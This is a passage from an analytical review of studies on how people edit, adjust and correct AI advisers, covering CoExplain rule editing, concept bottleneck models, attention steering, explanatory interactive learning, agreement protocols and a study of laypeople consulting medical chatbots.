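AI help roughly halved both editing time and rounds of changes. Manual editors spent 7.18 minutes per task over 3.62 rounds, while AI-assisted editors spent 3.36 minutes over 1.59 rounds. Participants accepted 89.74% of the AI's suggested edits. That could mean the suggestions were good or that students deferred to them, and the interviews contain signs of both. A pharmacy student accepted a new cut-off for maximum heart rate because the numbers were unfamiliar. Another participant gave up their own structure because they expected the AI to produce a better one. A third objected when the AI dropped bathrooms and bedrooms from the house-price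 rule.

The comparison between manual and AI-assisted editing doesn't appear to be randomized. Chen and colleagues write that they assigned participants to the three groups at random, but the manual editors appear to be the same 14 students who took part in the earlier design study. Both groups are labeled E1 to E14, and according to the paper, the main evaluation includes the earlier group's predictions. CoExplain didn't exist when those students took part, so they can't have been randomly assigned to edit by hand.

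The design study also asked students to think aloud while editing, which could have lengthened the manual editors' times and improved their predictions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, suspected that thinking aloud made their own participants examine explanations more closely. AI help probably saves time, but how much is uncertain.

### Accuracy in the two populations

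The researchers tested each final AI on held-out cases from both populations.

| AI | Accuracy, training population | Accuracy, guideline population |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.9% | 49.5% |
| Manually edited | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| Edited with AI help | 69.9% | 75.7% |

Manual editing lowered accuracy by 19.1 points in the training population and raised it by 21.9 points in the population that the guideline came from. With AI help, the loss was 9.0 points and the gain was 26.2. The AI-assisted rules were twice as far from the guideline as the manually edited ones, but more accurate in the guideline's own population. Closeness to a good guideline is therefore a poor measure of a rule's accuracy, even where the guideline applies.

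The evidence for the gains is weaker than the averages suggest. Chen and colleagues treated results as significant only at p ≤ 0.002, because they made up to 25 comparisons. In the training population, the differences between groups met that threshold. In the guideline population, the main effect of group was not significant, but its interaction with the task was (p < 0.0001). How much editing helped therefore depended on the task, and an average gain of 22 or 26 points may include a task where editing helped little or did harm. The comparison also used only three unedited AIs, one for each task, and recruiting more readers wouldn't have changed that.

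The interface showed editors the accuracy of their current tree on "the training set", but the paper also doesn't specify which population those cases came from. This matters because people adjust their rules to raise a score they can see. If the cases came from the training population, the manual editors kept their rules despite evidence against them. If they came from the guideline population, the editors' score rose as they moved towards the target.

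### Editing compared with labelling cases

People can also pass on what they know by labelling cases for the AI to learn from. Chen and colleagues simulated this for heart disease using 460 records, retraining the original AI on growing numbers of labelled guideline cases. It needed 148 cases to match the average result of AI-assisted editing. Labelling them would take 16.28 minutes at 6.6 seconds a case, a rate from 2009 research on annotation, compared with 3.36 minutes for editing.

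The labels in this comparison came from the guideline tree, not a person, and a computer can apply the tree to all 460 records almost instantly. Someone who already has the rule in writing therefore wouldn't need to label records by hand. The 16 minutes are relevant only when the knowledge is in someone's head, and then the editing time should include working out the rule, which participants were given. A clinician would probably also make more mistakes than the tree and take longer than 6.6 seconds per label. The comparison makes a reasonable case that one rule can replace many labels, but the fivefold saving in time is specific to this set-up.

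### When editing pays

A clinic that had to choose one of these AIs would need to know what kinds of patients to expect. The paper doesn't calculate this, but its averages are enough for a rough answer. Let g be the share of future cases that resemble the guideline population. Overall accuracy, in percentage points, is then

unedited: 78.9 − 29.4g

manually edited: 59.8 + 11.6g

edited with AI help: 69.9 + 5.8g

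An edited AI does better once g passes

break-even share = accuracy lost / (accuracy lost + accuracy gained)

For manual editing, this is 19.1 / (19.1 + 21.9), or about 47%. For AI-assisted editing, it is 9.0 / (9.0 + 26.2), or about 26%.

| Share of cases like the guideline population | Unedited | Manually edited | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.0% | 61.0% | 70.5% |
| 30% | 70.1% | 63.3% | 71.6% |
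| 50% | 64.2% | 65.6% | 72.8% |
| 80% | 55.4% | 69.1% | 74.5% |

If only one patient in ten resembles those in the guideline, either kind of editing makes the AI worse overall, even though it works as intended for those patients. The gains in the guideline population are also uncertain. If the true gains were half as large, the break-even share would rise to 64% for manual editing and 41% with AI help. The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad, so a clinic that most fears missing heart disease would have to count missed cases and false alarms separately.

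Often the clinic could use the unedited AI for one population and the AI-assisted version for the other, as long as it can tell which population each patient belongs to. With equal numbers of patients from each population, accuracy would be 77.3%, higher than for any single AI in the table. In the heart disease task, the clinic would need to know only the patient's sex, which the dataset contained but the AI didn't use.

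### Nobody made a joint decision

These accuracies are for AIs working alone. The participants never decided whether a patient was at high risk, so the study has no joint decisions to score. Better simulation accuracy might lead to better decisions, since someone who can predict an AI's answers may also notice when those answers are wrong, but the study did not test this.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this by giving people photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content was above some percentage. One group predicted the AI's answer, and another used its advice to make the judgment themselves. The AI explained its answers with either four similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. People predicted the AI equally well with both explanations, at 64%. But when people made the decision themselves and the AI was wrong, they were right 63%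 of the time with similar meals and only 48% with ingredient lists. The prediction test therefore failed to show the most important difference between the two explanations. Most people in the prediction group trusted the AI with similar meals more, while most in the decision group trusted the AI with ingredient lists more.

In the CoExplain study, editing could have made joint decisions worse while making the AI better. Suppose a participant decides alone by applying the rule she has written, so her accuracy matches the manually edited AI's, at 71.4% in the guideline population and 59.8% in the training population. She sees equal numbers of cases from each and can tell which is which. With the unedited AI, she can use her own rule for guideline cases and the AI for the rest, which gives about 75% accuracy. After she puts her rule into the AI, the two always agree, so the AI can no longer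 improve on her answers for training cases. Their joint accuracy falls to 65.6%, although the AI's own accuracy has risen slightly, from 64.2% to 65.6%.

If she can't tell the populations apart and follows the AI, the edit helps a little. The study can't show which of these cases is closer to what people would do, because participants weren't asked to decide.

### Editors were predicting their own rules

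Editors and readers were also predicting different AIs. Both groups had studied the same guideline. The readers then predicted an AI that had learned from other data, while the editors wrote a rule that resembled the guideline and predicted an AI built from that rule. One editor said, "I know the rule well because I created it."

In the walk-in clinic example, if the clinician replaces the software's breathing rule with her fever rule, she can predict its answer for all four patients by applying the rule she already believed. Her simulation accuracy is perfect, but she has learned nothing about why breathing rate matters in older patients.

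The editors' higher scores could therefore come from better learning or from an AI that was easier to predict. Some AI-assisted editors did learn from the data. One came to accept that age wasn't a strong factor in the task. But the scores don't separate such cases from those where the AI had only moved closer to the user's views. Baer and colleagues also found that some people who accurately predicted an AI's answers described the wrong rule when asked what it used, so people can score well on prediction and still misunderstand the AI.

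Participants' ratings can't resolve this. On a scale from −3 to +3, manual editors rated their understanding of the AI's decisions at 1.69, AI-assisted editors at 1.36 and readers at 0.31. But in Baer and colleagues' exploratory analysis, such ratings correlated with prediction scores only when the explanations were fully correct.

### The guideline was both the starting point and the target

The researchers gave participants the guideline rule at the start, then measured how close each participant's tree was to it. Anyone who copied the rule without thinking would have scored zero, a perfect match. The manual editors' average of 3.13 shows that they kept most of the rule, but it doesn't show that editing revealed or repaired anything.

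Accuracy in the guideline population is a better test because it depends on true outcomes. But the researchers derived the rule from that same population, so the knowledge participants started with was sure to be relevant there. Real users may bring rules that are outdated, half-remembered or wrong. The study shows that people without technical training can put a good rule into a neural network, but it didn't test whether users' own rules are good enough to add.

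The experiment lacks an obvious comparison with a network converted directly from the guideline, without human editing. In the design study, the guideline rules were more accurate than the students' own rules. Most students still preferred their own because they made sense to them, and one student felt that the more she focused on accuracy, the less she used logic. If the unedited guideline would also have outperformed the final AIs in its own population, the participants' changes reduced the benefit.

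### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would keep the two populations but ask participants for the final decision and score it against the true outcome. All participants would study the same guideline, and each of five groups would get a different kind of help.

| Group | Help with each decision |
|---|---|
| Unaided | None beyond the guideline |
| Readers | Advice from the original AI, with its tree |
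| Editors | Advice from an AI that follows their edits |
| Editors without effect | Advice from the original AI, whatever they edit |
| Recipients | Advice from an AI that another participant edited |

The unaided group would show whether the edited AI adds anything for people who already know the rule. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, people without AI were right 46% of the time and people with it 72%, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. The 72% would be hard to interpret without the other two figures. A separate unaided group is also a better comparison than asking everyone to answer first without AI, because answering first can improve the final decision, as it did in research that Buçinca and colleagues cite.

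Including a group whose edits don't change the AI would separate the benefits of a changed AI from those of editing itself. Writing a rule might make people think harder about the cases, and believing that a system helps can change performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people performed better and faster with a fake AI even after the researchers had told them to expect it to perform poorly. Warning participants about the system therefore can't replace a group whose edits do nothing.

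Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, showed that such a group is feasible. They told some participants that a system was learning from their feedback, paused for 45 seconds between rounds as if it were updating, and changed nothing. In their image experiment, these participants tended to agree that the system used their feedback correctly, averaging 4.71 on a seven-point scale. In two experiments on classifying textbook passages, participants thought the system became more accurate, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. The group that gave no feedback thought so too, so feedback wasn't the cause. Still, a user's impression that a system has improved is weak evidence that it has.

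The effect of fake controls may be small. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, gave 762 people a Twitter feed with a working slider, a fake one or none. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who used it. It also shuffled the posts, so the researchers had to check separately whether people simply preferred a random order. To avoid this problem, an edit meant to have no effect should leave the AI's advice unchanged.

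People editing rules in CoExplain would soon notice if the AI ignored a rule on their screen. The experiment could therefore have participants finish all their editing first, then show both editing groups only the AI's answers. Researchers could tell everyone beforehand that the system might not use their edits, which would make the deception milder. As in Baer and colleagues' study, the final cases should come without feedback, so that participants don't keep learning during the test.

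Comparing editors with recipients would show whether writing a rule has a benefit of its own. If editors made better decisions than recipients who had the same AI and tree, the generation effect would be a good explanation. If both groups did equally well, an organisation could let a few people edit the tree and give everyone else the edited version.

Researchers should report the two populations separately, because a good result in one is weak evidence about the other. People may not reduce their reliance on an AI when it handles unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) describes an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which participants relied on the AI more in such cases, although it was less accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* also found that the relationship between human and AI forecasts can change between topics in ways that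 are hard to anticipate.

The groups would have to be much larger than 14 or 15. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 decisions per group in each population, or 63 people per group judging 20 cases from each population. In practice they would need more people, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

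## Correcting answers, inputs, concepts and attention

To edit a rule, as CoExplain's users did, people must be able to put what they know into if-then form. Clinicians often can't, and may only feel that a risk estimate is too low or notice that the software has misread an X-ray.

Designers have therefore let users correct systems at other points. Suppose the walk-in clinic buys software that estimates the risk of pneumonia from a patient's chart and chest X-ray. The software reports a low risk for a patient the clinician is worried about. She might correct it in any of these ways.

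| What she corrects | Example | How the software responds | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | Raises the risk from 30% to 40% | Records her figure | This case |
| An input | Changes the breathing rate from 18 to 28 | Recalculates | This case |
| A concept | Marks "fluid in the lung" as present | Recalculates from the new list of concepts | This case |
| Attention | Selects the lower left lung | Recalculates from that part of the X-ray | This case |
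| A reason | Marks a printed label on the X-ray as irrelevant | Learns to rely less on the label | All later cases |

Only marking a reason as wrong changes the model itself. After any of the other corrections, the software would make the same mistake with the next similar patient.

### Adjusting a forecast

People often stop using an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether giving people a little control would reduce it.

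In their first experiment, 288 people used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to predict the student's percentile rank on a maths test. People earned more if their forecasts were closer. A statistical model that used the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged for all 20 students and not using them at all, and only 32% chose the model. Among people who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose the model, as did 73% of those who could overrule ten of the 20 forecasts.

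When people could change the model's forecasts, the size of the change allowed hardly affected how many chose to use it. In a second experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71% when they could move them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. Those who chose the model moved its forecasts by only half to two-thirds of what the limit allowed.

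In both experiments, people who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't. The adjustments themselves contributed little, because moving every forecast by 2 percentiles can't change the average error by more than 2 percentiles. People who couldn't adjust the model did worse because more of them rejected it and relied on their own, less accurate forecasts.

The participants had no information about the students that the model lacked, so a tight limit on their adjustments did little harm. It would do more harm where the user knows something important that the model doesn't. The shop manager who knew that a school was about to buy 40 umbrellas needed to raise the forecast from 100 to 140. If the software had let her raise it by only 2, she might have been happier to use it but might still have run out of umbrellas.

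In a third experiment, with 818 people, those who had been able to adjust a model's forecasts were more satisfied after using it and seeing its errors, thought more highly of it and were more likely to choose it again. Dietvorst and colleagues also repeated their main result with a different forecasting task. In another study, people preferred the forecasts of an earlier, non-expert participant when they could modify them, so the effect seems to apply to imperfect advice in general. People used the model in these experiments less than they should have, but being able to adjust forecasts would presumably make them more willing to use a bad model too.

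### Supplying the inputs

If a nurse records 18 breaths a minute and the clinician counts 28, correcting the number changes the software's answer but not its rule. Correcting inputs suits users who can observe an input the model uses, even if they don't know what it implies.

Gomez and colleagues tested users of that kind on a bird-naming task. The 28 participants, mostly graduate students, could name fewer than one bird in five on a preliminary test, but they could describe what they saw. Each judged 24 suggestions from an AI, in three set-ups. In one, they looked at the photograph and asked for the AI's suggestion. In another, they first described at least three features of the bird, such as the colour or pattern of a body part. In the third, guided set-up, the AI proposed which features to describe.

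The descriptions had no effect on the AI's suggestions, which the researchers had fixed in advance, with 15 right and nine wrong. A two-second animation imitated the AI processing each new feature. Fixing the suggestions kept the AI's accuracy the same in all three set-ups, so any difference in agreement came from the experience of taking part.

People agreed with 34% of the suggestions when they only asked for them, 50% when they described the bird by choosing its features, and 48% in the guided version. They also decided faster after describing the bird. But they were no better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They accepted 51% of the right suggestions and 49% of the wrong ones when they described the bird, and 47% and 50% in the guided version. Compared with only asking, the guided version roughly doubled the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, yet three-quarters of participants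 preferred it for future use.

The study wasn't designed to test whether a working version of this system would improve the AI's answers, but it does show why agreement is a poor measure of success for such a feature. Someone who has carefully described a bird's wing has good reason to trust the description, but no way to check whether the AI matches that wing to the right species.

### Editing concepts

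A *concept bottleneck model* makes each prediction in two steps. An encoder first estimates whether certain named concepts, such as a striped chest, are present in an image. A simpler model then predicts the answer from those estimates alone, so a user who changes an estimate can change the answer.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built one to distinguish two North American birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. It gives each of six concepts a value between −1 (absent) and 1 (present). With invented weights and only three of the concepts, the final step might be

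score = 1.5 × striped chest + 1 × white throat − 2 × warm-coloured chest

probability of Savannah sparrow = σ(score)

where σ is the sigmoid function that CoExplain also uses. Suppose the encoder processes a photograph of a Savannah sparrow and gives values of −0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The score is −0.9 + 0.8 − 0.4 = −0.5, which makes the probability 38%, so the model answers "Le Conte's". The user can see stripes on the chest and clicks on that concept. Its value becomes 1, the score rises to 1.9 and the probability to 87%, and the answer changes to "Savannah".

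The click corrects what the model detected in one photograph. The encoder may still miss the stripes on the next bird. The user also can't change the weights, so someone who thinks throat colour is irrelevant can't make the model ignore it. In this interface, a click can only reverse a concept, so the user could change the weak 0.2 for a warm-coloured chest to −1 but couldn't strengthen it to 1.

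Bogani and colleagues tested such models on 705 people. Of these, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and 342 identified sparrows. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right, and never learned whether their answers were correct. The table shows how often people were right with each kind of help.

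| Help | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

On emails, every kind of help was better than none, but the three kinds didn't differ significantly. Letting people edit the concepts had no detectable benefit over showing them only the model's answer. Seeing the concepts did help with the emails the model got wrong. People got 68% of those right when they could see the concepts but not edit them, compared with 55% when they saw only the answer.

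On the bird task, people who could see or edit the concepts did significantly better than unaided people, while those who saw only the answer did not. The rise from 79% to 83% is weak evidence that editing helped, because it was not significant (p = 0.637) and people who could see the concepts without editing them reached 82%.

People were more likely to change a concept the model had got wrong than one it had got right. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones in the bird task, and 22% and 9% in the email task. The email concepts were vaguer, which may be why editing them didn't help. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. A user who edits a concept such as "operational tone" may therefore be reading the phrase differently rather than correcting a mistake by the model. People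 were also more confident about emails to begin with, and so had less reason to consult the concepts.

About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did so (36% for emails and 35% for birds). Excluding them raises the bird group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, significantly better than that of people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues caution that the people who chose to edit may have been more motivated, but doubt that this explains the whole improvement, because excluding non-editors in the email task made no such difference.

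That argument isn't conclusive, since extra care may help more when the answer is visible in a photograph. The published averages also imply that the 30 people who never edited a bird concept scored about 77%, while people who saw the same information but had no edit button scored 82%. With so few people, the difference could be chance, but it is also what we would expect if less careful participants were less likely to edit. It is safer to compare everyone in the groups the researchers assigned them to. In that comparison, being able to edit the concepts raised scores by one percentage point over only seeing them.

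Even that comparison is imperfect, because the researchers excluded 38% of the people they recruited for the bird task, mostly for failing attention checks. Two-thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. The people left in that group were therefore probably unusually careful, so the benefit of the model's help may be larger than the comparison shows.

### Steering attention

A user who can't name the important concept may still know where to look. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always…* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a model that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of similar, labelled photographs. The interface divides the photograph into a grid of 49 patches, and users choose which ones the model compares. In one example, the model uses only patches from the bird's body and answers "summer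 tanager". When the user adds the beak, it correctly answers "cardinal".

Eighteen people, most of them graduate students in machine learning, made 1,400 decisions about whether the model's first answer was right. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model's first answer was wrong on half of them. Participants judged correctly 72.68% of the time with a fixed explanation and 73.57% when they could steer the model, a difference that was not significant. In both cases, they recognised only about 60% of the wrong answers.

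The results suggest that people used steering to test the model, and treated an answer that stayed the same as more likely to be right.

| What happened when the user steered | How often people judged the first answer correctly |
|---|---|
| Right answer stayed the same | 90.80% |
| Right answer became wrong | 75.21% |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 52.55% |
| Wrong answer changed to another wrong one | 62.11% |
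| Wrong answer became right | 65.43% |

A change in the model's answer made people more suspicious, which helped when the first answer was wrong and hurt when it was right. A model that gives the same answer after looking at different patches is still drawing on the same training and labelled photographs, so the second answer is not fully independent evidence. The radiologists described earlier overlooked a similar overlap when they treated their evidence as independent.

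Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons why steering didn't help more. The birds were large and well centred, so the model's attention was usually in the right place already, and the model's other weaknesses limited what better attention could achieve. The participants' knowledge may also have limited the benefit. They were experts in machine learning, and someone who doesn't know that the beak distinguishes a cardinal from a tanager has no reason to select it. A better test would be to have a radiologist direct a model to a faint shadow in a crowded image.

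All three bird studies also took their photographs from versions of the same collection, so together they cover less ground than their number suggests.

### Marking a reason as wrong

*Explanatory interactive learning* is meant to make a correction last. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, by Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, describes it as a loop with two steps. The first is a debugging session, in which the system shows the user a series of cases, each with the model's answer and an explanation, such as a highlighted region of an image. The user marks anything in the explanation that the model shouldn't rely on. In the second step, the system updates the model with this feedback.

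One way to do the update is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = error in the answers + λ × (influence of the marked inputs)²

Here λ sets how strongly the user's feedback counts. Suppose a hospital prints a label on the X-rays of its sickest patients, and a model learns to use it:

score = a × shadow on the lung + b × label

Each input is 1 if present and 0 if not, and the model outputs "ill" when the score is at least 0.5. In the hospital's records, every ill patient has both the shadow and the label, and nobody else has either. A model with a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 therefore gets every case right, and so does one with a = 1 and b = 0. At a clinic that doesn't print labels, the model that relies on the label gives ill patients a score of 0.2 and misses them all.

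When a user marks the label as a bad reason, training adds λ × b² to the loss, where b is the weight on the label. The label and the shadow coincide perfectly in the hospital's records, so training lowers b from 0.8 and moves the weight to the shadow. The model's accuracy on those records is 100% before and after, so testing on them would reveal neither the problem nor the repair. In real data, two such clues rarely coincide perfectly, and penalising one can lower accuracy on the old records while improving it elsewhere.

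The method depends on people giving good feedback over many cases. Earlier research had suggested that the order of the cases might interfere, because people who saw a model's mistakes first came to distrust it, while those who saw its successes first relied on it too much. Pesenti and colleagues tested this with 713 people. Each participant saw a series of blurred photographs, each with a box where a fictitious model had supposedly located a face, and had six seconds to confirm or move the box.

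In the first experiment, everyone saw 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. The share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for a third. After people had confirmed or moved the boxes, average coverage of the face was 75% or 76% in every group. People who had seen more mistakes early on were slightly less likely to accept a wrong box in difficult photographs. In the second experiment, the model's accuracy differed between groups in the first session. The researchers then told everyone that the model had been updated. In the next session, average coverage was 78% in every group, and the accuracy people had seen earlier had no significant effect on their agreement with the model.

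Order therefore seems to be a minor concern, at least when people know that the model has changed. A larger problem is that people moved some correct boxes off target. In the first experiment, when the model's box was already perfect but the photograph was difficult, people's final boxes covered only about 67% of the face. A real system would have learned from those mistakes. Finding a face also requires no special knowledge, so the study doesn't show how well people would correct explanations in a field where they are less sure of themselves. No one retrained a model on the feedback to see whether it improved.

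### What a correction feature does to trust

Letting people give feedback can change how they feel about a model before the feedback has any effect. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues asked people to review a model that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. Some could tell it the right answer for each email, some could name the three words that should have mattered most, and some could give no feedback. Half of each group also saw the three words that had most influenced the model. One experiment used a weak model (76.5% accurate) and another used a strong one (94.4% accurate), with 180 people in each experiment. The model didn't change while people were using it, and those who gave feedback knew the system would apply it only later.

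With the weak model, people who could give feedback were less frustrated and trusted the model more. Explanations increased frustration and reduced trust because they exposed the model's poor choice of words. People who saw these flaws but could not respond had the worst experience. With the strong model, explanations were more reassuring, and asking people to name important words without showing them the model's own words reduced trust compared with asking for nothing.

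Many participants also expected the model to improve by itself. After using the weak model, 82% of the people who had given feedback and 53% of those who had given none thought it would now be right about an email it had previously got wrong. Some assumed that such programs learn from their mistakes as they go. This belief could be dangerous in a clinic, where a clinician who overrides the software ten times may assume that it has learned from her and stop checking for the error.

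Feedback doesn't always raise trust. Pesenti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which letting people correct a model lowered their trust in it and their impression of its accuracy. In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, compared with people who saw only the answer, those who edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the system could do better than a novice, although overall trust scores didn't differ significantly. Correcting a model means looking closely at its mistakes, so the effect on trust probably depends on how many it makes.

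Learning when to trust the model is more important, and *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested a debugging exercise designed to teach this. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. After ten reviews, most of them did the debugging exercise on eight more. They corrected the words that the AI had highlighted as its reasons, said whether its advice was right, and then learned what they had missed. Everyone then judged another ten reviews.

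Accuracy fell from 67% to 63% among the people who did the exercise. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 28% of the time, down from 34% before the exercise, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Seeing both good and bad advice seems to have made people more stubborn rather than more discerning, as the researchers had expected it would.

He and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the AI's weaknesses gave people a bad impression of it. The AI was right on only half of the reviews in the exercise, so anyone who thought these were typical would have had reason to rely on it less. But participants' average estimate of the AI's accuracy was about 58% both before and after the exercise, so it doesn't seem to have changed many people's opinion of the AI. Tiredness may have contributed, since the session took 51 minutes on average instead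 of the planned 30. The order in which people saw the AI's good and bad advice made no significant difference.

### Where corrections improved accuracy

User feedback produced the clearest improvement after Smith-Renner and colleagues' experiment, when they applied each participant's feedback to the weak model. Adding the 20 emails a participant had labelled to the 16 the model had originally learned from raised its accuracy from 76.5% to 83.6% on average. Using the words participants had picked raised it to 86.2%. The researchers increased each word's weight by 20% for the sport the participant had named and reduced it by 20% for the other. Applying this feedback improved the model's answers to emails the participant had never seen, unlike changing a forecast or editing a concept.

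The feedback worked because users knew much more than the model and could express what they knew in a form it could use. For example, someone who knows that "goalie" means hockey can pass that on in one word. Almost everyone could tell the two sports apart. Users mislabelled only 1% of the emails and were unsure about 8%, while the model had seen just eight examples of each sport.

The other studies usually lacked one of these conditions. The people forecasting test scores had no information about the students that the model lacked, and they gained only because being able to adjust its forecasts led them to use it. People steering the bird classifier mostly pointed it at birds it could already find. In the email task with editable concepts, users were familiar with such emails and may well have had something to add, but a disputed label like "operational tone" was a poor way to express it.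 Stripes on a sparrow's chest were easier to agree on, and editing may have helped a little in that task. The hotel-review exercise collected corrections but didn't use them to change the AI, so it could have improved decisions only by making people better judges of the AI's advice.

Before releasing a correction feature, a team can check for this by collecting corrections from a small group of users, applying them to a copy of the model and testing that copy on new cases. If accuracy doesn't improve, the feature may still make people more willing to use the model, but that is worthwhile only if the model is good enough to rely on.

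## Correcting an AI adviser in conversation

The correction tools described so far gave users something specific to change, such as a threshold, a concept or part of an image. With a language model, a clinician can type that the answer is wrong and say why. She no longer has to express what she knows as one of those changes, but the model has to infer from her words what to change and how much weight to give them.

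### What two ideal reasoners would do

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two ideal reasoners must assign the same probability to an event if they started with the same prior and their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. Having the same prior means that they assigned the same probabilities before either saw any evidence. Common knowledge means that both know the current probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen quite different evidence. It assumes that both update correctly by Bayes' rule and that each can count on the other to do so.

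Aumann's example is a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at first. After some tosses, the chance of heads on the next one is

(heads seen + 1) / (tosses seen + 2)

Two people each see one coin toss that the other doesn't. In the first round, the person who saw heads announces a 2/3 chance of heads, and the person who saw tails announces 1/3. Each can now infer what the other saw, so in the second round both use one head in two tosses and announce 1/2.

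They agree this quickly because each can work out the other's evidence from the figure announced. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, the figures are ambiguous, because three heads and a tail would also give 2/3. Suppose the 2/3 comes from a single toss and the 1/3 from four. The combined evidence is two heads in five tosses, which gives 3/7, or 43%. The two people could still reach agreement by exchanging revised figures, but saying how many tosses they had seen would be much quicker.

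Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree about probabilities, perhaps because each suspects the other of systematic bias. A clinician and a model are even less likely to meet the conditions of his agreement theorem, since they don't share a prior and neither updates perfectly.

### A conversation with weaker requirements

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace Aumann's assumptions with a condition that one can check against outcomes. For each case, the procedure is as follows:

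1. The model gives a probability.
2. The person sees it and replies with their own.
3. The two take turns revising until one figure is within a set tolerance, ε, of the one before.
4. Both learn the true outcome.

Neither side has to reveal its evidence. Each must be *conversation-calibrated*, which means its figures are right on average, given the figure the other side has just announced. For example, take all the patients for whom the software announced a 30% risk of pneumonia and the clinician replied with 60%. If she is conversation-calibrated, 60% of them have pneumonia.

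Because of this condition, the conversation improves accuracy. Squared error is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for pneumonia, 0 otherwise). For these patients, the software's 30% has an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.7² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.33, and the clinician's 60% has 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The improvement, 0.09, is the square of the gap between 0.3 and 0.6. Every large disagreement therefore reduces the error by at least a fixed amount, and because the error can't fall below zero, large disagreements must eventually stop.

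With enough cases, all but a fraction δ of the conversations end within

2 / (ε² × δ) rounds

and the final figures have a lower average squared error than the first figures from either side. If the tolerance is 10 percentage points and one conversation in ten may run longer, the limit is 2,000 rounds. That is a worst case, and many conversations could end after two or three, but it is no practical promise for a busy clinic. If the two sides exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, the limit falls to about 100. The limit doesn't depend on how complicated the evidence is.

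Collina and colleagues also show how to turn any predictive model into one that meets the condition. The number of cases their guarantee requires grows with 1/(ε⁶δ³), which is a billion at the same settings. It is harder to make a person meet the condition. The radiologists described earlier counted the same evidence twice, so their revised probabilities would probably not meet it.

### Agreeing without sharing what they know

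A user and an AI adviser can also agree too early. Suppose a drug comes in two versions, each of which suits one of two equally common types of patient and harms the other. The clinician knows the patient's type but not which version the pharmacy has in stock, while the software has a record of the version but not the patient's type. Both put the risk of harm at 50%, so they agree and the conversation ends. Sharing either fact would have let them work out whether the drug would harm the patient.

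The drug example is a clinical version of one in *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives a condition that rules out such cases. Whenever a prediction from the combined facts would beat a constant guess, at least one side must be able to beat that guess, if only slightly, with its own facts. The drug example fails this condition because neither fact is any use alone, although together they give certainty.

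If the condition holds and each side makes the best use of its own facts at every step, the conversation does as well as the best predictor in a chosen class that uses both sides' facts. The condition holds for weighted sums, like those in the heart-risk equations. *Collaborative Prediction* proves that the back-and-forth matters too, because even the best formula for combining the two sides' initial predictions can do worse than a predictor with all the facts.

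Language models have an advantage over these procedures because a person can give them facts as well as a probability. That helps only if the person knows which facts matter or the model prompts the person for them.

### Patients who consult a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested such conversations with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read a description of a patient, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and acted as though they were at home with the problem. They chose one of five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

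The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| Model | Model alone, given the full description | Model, in conversation with a participant | Participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | below 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | below 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The models alone were right about which action to take 56.3% of the time, while people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

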